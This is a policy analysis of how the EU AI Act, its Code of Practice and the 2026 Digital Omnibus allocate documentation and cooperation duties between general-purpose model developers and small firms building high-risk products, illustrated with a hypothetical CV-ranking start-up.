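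National Law Review's *European Parliament Agrees on Position on the AI Act* describes Article 28a as restricting unfair contract terms that a supplier of components for a high-risk system imposes on an SME or start-up. For example, a term that excluded the supplier's liability for gross negligence would not have bound the small firm. Muller had predicted in March that Parliament would propose such a ban to stop developers from using their terms and conditions to escape liability to their customers.

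This provision was the one in the drafts most clearly written for small downstream companies. Its wording closely followed an article on unfair terms in the Commission's 2022 proposal for the Data Act, a law on access to data, so Parliament had a model for it outside the debate on general-purpose AI.

### The deal of December 2023

Spain chaired the Council of the EU during the last months of negotiation. Before the fourth trilogue, its officials sent member states a Council note that described possible compromises on foundation models but contained no draft wording. At the end of November, France, Germany and Italy still did not support the Spanish approach, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise*. The negotiators reached agreement on 8 December after a 36-hour session (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation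 and the European Union AI Act*).

The deal replaced the Council's plan to apply adapted high-risk requirements and Parliament's separate category of foundation models with a chapter on general-purpose AI models that has two tiers of duties. According to a late note from the Council presidency, the new rules required more centralised oversight through a new AI Office, while national authorities would supervise AI systems.

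AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) reproduces the final text. Article 53(1)(b) requires every developer of a general-purpose model to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. The information must give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enable them to comply with the Act. Annex XII sets out the minimum content. Article 53 also requires a technical file for the authorities, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

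Developers of open-source models do not have to supply the technical file or the Annex XII information if they publish the model's parameters, architecture and instructions for use, unless the model has systemic risk. This condition is weaker than the one Mozilla proposed. The public summary gives downstream firms some information about the training data, but the developer does not have to say publicly how it curated that data.

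Under Article 51, a model falls into the upper tier, for models with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it. The Act presumes these capabilities when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model fail), to assess and reduce systemic risks, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against cyberattacks. These duties are the closest the Act comes to an assessment at the source. A small firm benefits if the developer finds and repairs a fault, but Article 55 does not entitle the firm to see the results.

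Article 89(2) lets downstream providers complain to the AI Office that a developer has broken the Act. A complaint must give the developer's contact point, the relevant facts and the provisions concerned. This partly addresses ALLAI's objection about goodwill, because a firm that receives no documentation can now turn to a regulator. But the firm still has to make a case against a company whose model it needs, and complaining does not by itself get it the missing documents.

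The final Act omits Parliament's Article 28a. The remaining provision on contracts lets the AI Office recommend voluntary model terms, which are free to use. These terms may save a small firm some legal fees, but a large supplier can decline to use them.

### Ruling out high-risk use

Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk replaces the original provider as the system's provider. The Act did not adopt FLI's idea that both could be providers of the same system.

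The original provider still has to cooperate. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, specified what this involves. Under the current wording, given in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, cooperation includes providing technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing.

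However, Article 25(2) does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The 2024 wording exempted such a provider from handing over documentation. The amended text makes the duty more specific, but also states explicitly that such a provider need not cooperate either.

Article 25(2) resembles Article 4c, but it removes only the duty of the underlying model's developer to help the new provider, whereas Article 4c would have removed all the developer's duties under Article 4b. The developer must still supply the Annex XII information and, if the model has systemic risk, comply with Article 55.

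The new exception is also easier to use. Article 4c required good faith, excluded developers that had reason to expect misuse, and obliged developers to act on misuse they learned of. Article 25(2) requires only a clear statement. A developer that knows many customers use its system for recruitment could apparently refuse to help them as long as its terms forbid that use. FLI's objection therefore still applies to the closer help that a high-risk product needs, though no longer to basic information about the model.

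Article 25(4) offers another route by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2024 text listed suppliers of systems, tools, services, components and processes. The 2026 amendment added suppliers of AI models, so Article 25(4) now clearly covers model developers. It has no exception for suppliers that rule out high-risk use. But a developer that forbids recruitment tools is unlikely to sign an agreement to support one, and the small firm has little power to make it sign.

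### What the ten-person firm can now obtain

Recruitment stayed on the list of high-risk uses, so the firm with the CV-ranking tool remains a provider with the full set of duties. Annex XII helps it most with technical documentation. The developer has to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to integrate it. The firm can copy this description into its own file.

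Annex XII also covers the type and origin of the training data and how the developer curated it. If the description is detailed enough, the firm might learn that the model was trained on little Estonian text and test the tool on more Estonian CVs. The firm is less certain to learn about the model's weaknesses. Article 53 requires the documentation to explain the model's limitations, but Annex XII does not require test results or a list of known failures.

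Several of the firm's gaps remain:

- It cannot inspect or correct the original training data. The developer's methods for detecting bias belong in the technical file for the authorities, which customers have no right to see.
- It may not learn whether the model resists instructions hidden in a CV. The Act requires adversarial testing only for models with systemic risk, and even then the developer need not show customers the results.
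- It has no right to advance notice of an update that could alter its rankings, although the developer must keep the documentation up to date.
- It still has to find the staff time for its own risk management and quality management.

Cooperation under Article 25 could close much of the second gap by giving the firm access for testing and information about failure modes. Whether the firm can get these depends on the developer's acceptable use policy, which Annex XII also requires the developer to provide. If that policy forbids recruitment tools, the firm will learn from the documentation that it needs another supplier.

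### What lawmakers said about small firms

The timing of the French draft suggests that the advocates had some influence, since France proposed Articles 4a to 4c less than eight weeks after Tegmark, Russell and Muller spoke in Parliament. FLI's proposed articles had the same numbers, but this shows only that both wanted the new rules near the start of the Act. France chose self-assessment and exempted developers that excluded high-risk uses, while FLI had asked for an outside assessment.

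France said it wanted to balance duties better between developers and the providers of high-risk systems, and to share responsibility fairly along the value chain (all the companies involved in making a product). That is the general principle behind the burden-shifting argument. The explanatory note mentions small companies only once, to say that small developers would be exempt.

Parliament came closer to the argument. In its recitals, it justified duties on foundation model developers partly on the grounds that downstream providers lack control over the model, which creates an imbalance of power. It justified Article 28a by the weak position of small firms, which may have to accept "take-it-or-leave-it" terms. This is the best evidence that lawmakers had accepted the reasoning, though it does not show that they got it from ALLAI or FLI. Gstrein and colleagues cite Kai Zenner, an adviser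 to the conservative member Axel Voss, who said Parliament wanted a "holistic value chain" approach. They list the aims as catching harms such as language bias early, making models more reliable and making their workings easier to understand. These would have been reasons to regulate developers even if all their customers were large companies.

The recitals of the final Act contain less about small downstream firms. Recital 101 says that downstream providers need a good understanding of a model to integrate it and meet their own obligations, but does not mention their size. Recital 85 repeats the French phrase "fair sharing of responsibilities". Recital 109 mentions SMEs, but as model developers who should have simpler ways to comply. The recitals on general-purpose models therefore treat small firms mainly as developers to protect from excessive costs, which was the concern of the French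 government and Mistral.

Other causes explain much of the rest. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, write that policymakers decided to add provisions on general-purpose AI after the release of ChatGPT. This cannot be true of the Council, whose ambassadors had agreed on the text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before the release. The explanation is much more plausible for Parliament's Article 28b. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk, and Corporate Europe Observatory counted 67 meetings on AI between members and lobbyists that month. Parliament then moved to separate, lighter duties for foundation models, a change that Corporate Europe Observatory attributes to the lobbying.

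Articles 51 and 55 stem from concern about systemic risk, and the copyright policy and the summary of training content stem from concern about copyright. Neither set of duties depends on who does the compliance work for a recruitment tool. The burden-shifting argument is a much better fit for the duty to inform customers in Article 53(1)(b) and for the right to complain. Even there, its effect is hard to separate from other influences, because six technology associations had also asked for a formal information-sharing mechanism by November 2023. The duty to inform customers probably survived because both sides could accept it, while most of the demands that only the advocates supported failed.

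### Demands and outcome

DIGITAL SME's three criteria for identifying dominant developers all appear in the Act. Article 51 bases its presumption on computing power, and under Annex XIII the Commission must consider the numbers of business users and end users when it designates a model. Google was already arguing against such criteria in October 2023, so negotiators were probably discussing them before DIGITAL SME published its plan.

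| What the advocates wanted | Who asked | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers in the Act itself | ALLAI, FLI, DIGITAL SME | Yes, in Articles 53 and 55 |
| High-risk requirements for the model | ALLAI, FLI | No; documentation for most models, plus evaluation and cybersecurity for those with systemic risk |
| Conformity assessment by an outside body | FLI; DIGITAL SME for dominant developers only | No |
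| Information for downstream companies | ALLAI, FLI, Mozilla | Yes, in Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII, with protection for trade secrets and an exemption for many open-source models |
| Developer and adapting company both responsible as providers | FLI | No; the adapting company alone is the provider of the high-risk system |
| No exemption for ruling out high-risk use | Brakel and Uuk, Mozilla | Partly; Article 53 applies regardless, but the duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) does not |
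| "Know your customer" checks | Brakel and Uuk | No |
| Ban on unfair contract terms for SMEs | Parliament, as Muller expected | No; voluntary model terms |
| Heavier duties for dominant developers, relief for small ones | DIGITAL SME | Partly; an upper tier based mainly on capability, and simpler compliance for small developers |

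## Do small companies now get what they need from model developers?

Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required developers of new general-purpose models to inform their customers. The duties of small firms that sell high-risk products begin in December 2027 at the earliest. So there is evidence of what developers have agreed to provide and what their customers expect to lack, but none yet of how a small firm fares when an authority checks its product.

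### What the Code of Practice makes developers hand over

The Act describes the required information in general terms. Independent experts worked out the details in a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act.

Signatories to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to give downstream companies documentation, keep it up to date and publish a contact point for requests. If a customer asks for more information that it needs to understand the model and comply with the Act, the developer must provide it within 14 days unless circumstances are exceptional. This deadline is probably the code's most useful addition for a small firm, since Article 53 sets none. But the developer may withhold trade secrets and confidential business information,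 and it is the first to judge what counts as either.

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which comes with the chapter, marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies.

| Subject | Downstream companies receive | Only authorities can request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | General architecture, range of the number of parameters, types and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Exact number of parameters, reasons for the design |
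| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, technical requirements | |
| Training data | Type, broad categories of origin, general description of cleaning and processing | Selection methods, amount, languages, regions and subjects, measures against bias |
| Training process | | Stages and methods, computing power, energy |

For the hypothetical firm with the CV-ranking tool, the division of the training data matters most. The firm learns from the form that the developer used text from web crawling and filtered out advertisements, but not how much of the text was Estonian. If the public summary of the training content doesn't help, the firm has to ask the developer, who may answer that the information is confidential. Like Annex XII, the form leaves out test results and known weaknesses, so the firm has to request these too.

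A national authority checking the firm's tool can obtain the restricted items through the AI Office, so it may know more about the model than the company responsible for the product. Customers do not get the same access because a secret shared with thousands of them would soon leak, whereas the authorities have a legal duty of confidentiality. But this leaves the small firm to defend its product without some of the evidence.

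*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, according to PPC Land, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. The Act still applies to these four companies when they sell models in the EU, but they have not promised to answer their customers within 14 days.

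Timing further limits the benefit. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. A small firm that built its product on an older model may therefore wait two years longer for documentation than one that chose a new model. During the first year, the AI Office also treated signatories that had not yet carried out all their commitments as acting in good faith.

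### When a company that fine-tunes becomes a model provider

Many small firms adapt a model by fine-tuning it on their own data. The Act does not specify when this makes them the provider of a new general-purpose model, with their own duties under Article 53. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) supply the missing criteria. They are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

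A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats using more than a third of the original model's training compute for the modification as an indication of such a change.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter and token:

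6 × (7 × 10^10) × (7 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

The threshold for a modification is therefore about 10^24. The ten-person firm fine-tunes the model on 50,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each and runs through them three times, which makes 150 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^8) ≈ 6 × 10^19 operations

This is less than one ten-thousandth of the threshold. Both calculations use the same number of parameters, so the result depends only on the amount of text. The firm would have to train the model on more than 2.3 trillion tokens to become its provider.

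A company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it has to use a fixed threshold instead. This is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other (European Commission, 2025). In the example, the threshold drops from 10^24 to about 3 × 10^22. The ten-person firm is still far below it. But a company that used 10^23 operations to train the model on a large archive of legal texts would exceed the threshold only if it did not know the developer's figure.

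Under the documentation form, only the authorities receive the figures for computing power and the amount of training data. Unless the developer publishes these figures, a customer could count as a model provider because it doesn't have them. This will rarely happen to a small firm, since 10^23 operations cost far more than ordinary fine-tuning, but it could affect companies that specialise in adapting large models.

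A company above the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, the company must also meet the upper tier's safety duties and notify the Commission. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold now, but more to do so as they use more computing power for modifications.

Under the test, almost no SME needs to worry about legally becoming a model developer, but the test doesn't reduce an SME's duties for its finished product.

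### Should modifiers have duties of their own?

The case for regulating modifiers is that they can undo the original developer's work. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) points out that modifiers can improve a model's capabilities or compromise its safety features. The Commission adds that the developer of a model with systemic risk cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change that risk.

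Modifiers are numerous and diverse, and there are rapidly more of them. Williams and colleagues think regulating them directly might be impractical and stifle innovation. They expect the law will have to require the original developers to reduce the risks of later modification. They think direct duties may also be justified where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. In other cases, governments could clarify how liability law applies to modifiers or issue voluntary guidance.

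This supports ALLAI's conclusion that the developer should do more, but for a different reason. ALLAI worried about small firms' compliance work, while Williams and colleagues worry about dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Their approach could harm small firms, because a developer that has to prevent dangerous modifications may restrict fine-tuning for everyone, including a company that only wants a better CV-ranking tool.

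Computing power is also an imperfect way to identify dangerous modifications. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) warn in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* that it may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as fine-tuning and similar techniques advance. Removing a model's safeguards, for example, may take very little computing power. A threshold low enough to cover that would also cover the ten-person firm, so a better test would have to consider what the modification does to the model.

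### What companies say they lack

The most direct evidence from downstream companies is *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), a study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It draws on 15 interviews from September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants. The researchers selected people for their different perspectives, and the companies ranged from start-ups to SAP and BMW. Such a sample can help identify problems but cannot establish how common they are. The developers' duties had also applied for at most three months, so the interviews and workshop provide little evidence of whether the new documentation works.

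A small legal technology company told the researchers that it had "no real insight" into how open-source models were trained, which made compliance in high-risk uses extremely difficult. The Act does little for this company because it exempts many open-source developers from giving their customers documentation. The Commission's guidelines narrow the exemption somewhat by not counting a licence as open-source if it forbids commercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. Developers that use such licences still have to supply the documentation.

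Other participants doubted that developers could provide everything. Jungheinrich, a large German maker of forklift trucks, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which the provider cannot give the user all the information because it doesn't know what the user will do. Google made much the same point in 2022, but it carries more weight from Jungheinrich, which is a customer. BMW asked who takes over duties that only the original developer can fulfil once a company has fine-tuned a model beyond the threshold. For copyright, the guidelines make the modifier responsible only for the data it added, but they set no comparable limit for the cybersecurity of models with systemic risk.

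The interview closest to the hypothetical firm was with Empion, a human resources company. Its head of research, Maria Zerhusen, said Empion had begun preparing early, with risk analyses and thorough validation of its systems, and called the requirements "by no means unfeasible". Empion is therefore a counterexample to the claim that firms building high-risk products cannot comply, although it had not yet had to prove its compliance to anyone. Zerhusen also objected to regulating the underlying technology at all, arguing that this constrains innovation at its core, so not every downstream company wants duties on model developers.

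Hacker and colleagues collected some complaints about information from model developers, but most had other causes, including overlapping laws, duplicate documentation and the lack of authorities to consult. A duty on developers could therefore remove only part of the burden that the companies described.

### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored the public disclosure of 13 developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points in a year, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. The companies were least open about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release.

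The fall is probably smaller than it looks. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators, made several others stricter, and scored some secretive companies for the first time. In 2024 every company submitted its own report, but in 2025 the Stanford team had to collect the information itself for six companies, including Mistral. Part of Mistral's drop may therefore reflect how little effort it put into the exercise.

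Like the 2023 Stanford scoring, the index measures what developers tell the public, and paying customers may receive more information. Companies that sell mainly to businesses were consistently more open, and IBM scored 95. This fits Creative Commons' prediction that developers who want business customers have a reason to help them. But that incentive has not made all the large suppliers open. The middle group, which included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, averaged only 36.

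Signatories of the Code of Practice scored slightly higher than other companies, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as usage policies. This is weak evidence that the code changed companies' behaviour, because it was only months old and more open companies may have been more willing to sign it. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the subjects that companies disclose least about. For training data, the Act is therefore more likely than the market to bring improvement.

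### News of incidents

A firm also needs to hear about faults that appear after it has launched its product. Suppose a flaw in a model makes another company's recruitment tool reject qualified applicants from one ethnic group. The ten-person firm would want to know immediately, because its own tool may do the same.

The Act does not ensure that small companies get what they need from model developers. Meyers and colleagues, writing for the Brussels think tank CERRE, found that developers below the systemic-risk tier have no duty to monitor their models after release, report serious incidents or share information about those incidents with downstream companies. Developers in the systemic-risk tier must report serious incidents to the authorities, but have no specific duty to warn the companies that build on their models. Those companies also don't have to tell the developer about incidents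 in their own products.

This finding is a reading of the law by three academics and policy researchers, with no data on how often developers withhold information about incidents. Amazon and Microsoft were among the project's supporters, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents. The finding also predates the 2026 amendment to Article 25, which requires some original providers to disclose known failure modes. A small firm might get incident information through that disclosure, or through a contract term if the developer agrees to one.

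Meyers and colleagues suggest that the omission may exist because the company behind the finished product often knows better than the model's developer whether the model or the rest of the system caused an incident. That reason is less convincing once the developer has traced a fault to its own model. Telling customers about the fault would cost far less than the outside assessment FLI wanted, and a small firm cannot learn about other companies' incidents by testing its own product more carefully.

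### Enforcement and the AI Omnibus

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from model developers, evaluate their models, require changes and recall a model from the market. It can also fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A small firm's complaint about missing documentation can now lead to a penalty. Small firms most need a ruling on which information a developer must give on request, and how far trade secrets excuse a refusal.

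Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (September 2026) says it is unclear how the AI Office would enforce the duties behind the code, even against signatories, and how much help the original provider owes a company that becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. It describes "a degree of legal fiction" in expecting a user to take over duties that presuppose knowledge or control of somebody else's system. ALLAI made a very similar point in 2022.

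The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new date for stand-alone systems, such as recruitment tools, as 2 December 2027. For systems that form part of products such as machinery and toys, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*.

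| Date | Model developers | Companies with high-risk products |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new models | |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission can impose fines | National authorities receive enforcement powers |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for older models | |
| 2 December 2027 | | Duties begin for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | | Duties begin for systems in regulated products |

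The Omnibus also gives companies wider access to regulatory sandboxes and creates one at EU level. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds definitions of SMEs and of "small mid-caps", the next size up. The Commission had proposed extending the simpler rules for SMEs to these larger firms. Such measures can reduce the cost of compliance and give a firm somewhere to test its product under supervision, but they do not supply missing information about the model.

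The delay also postpones the real test of the burden-shifting argument. ALLAI and DIGITAL SME predicted that small firms would be unable to meet some high-risk duties without the developer's help. The ten-person firm does not have to put its tool through a conformity assessment until December 2027. Before then, it cannot fail the assessment for lack of information about the model, or breach the law because a developer refuses its requests.

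Small companies already face some of the pressure, despite the delay. Doreen Soeder of Tiplu, a medical software company, told Hacker and colleagues that tenders had begun to include a promise that the product would meet all present and future legal requirements. A supplier that signs such a clause takes on a risk that depends partly on its model developer, regardless of when the Act's duties begin. The extra time could also help small firms, which can request documentation now, find out which developers answer within 14 days, and switch developers before the duties begin.

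### Where the advocates stand now

In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* (Toffaletti, 2025), DIGITAL SME asked that enforcement of the high-risk duties for SMEs begin no earlier than six months after all the relevant standards, sandboxes and guidance were ready. By October 2025, standards bodies had published only 15 of the 45 technical standards that companies would need. Eight member states had clearly designated their market surveillance authorities, and only Spain had a sandbox ready.

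The alliance got a delay, but it has fixed dates and applies to companies of every size. The negotiators dropped the idea of waiting for the standards, which Slaughter and May described in September 2026 as "still nowhere to be seen". If the standards are late again, small firms could face the same problem in December 2027.

Toffaletti blamed public authorities and standards bodies for the missing tools, rather than model developers for missing information. He still contrasted SMEs with the large model providers, whose compliance departments can absorb the burden. The complaints about tools and information are related, because a good standard could settle how far a small firm may rely on its supplier's documentation.

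Risto Uuk of FLI has argued for cutting red tape but not safeguards. That distinction is hard to apply to general-purpose AI, because the documentation that adds to a developer's paperwork also saves work for the small firms that build on its model.
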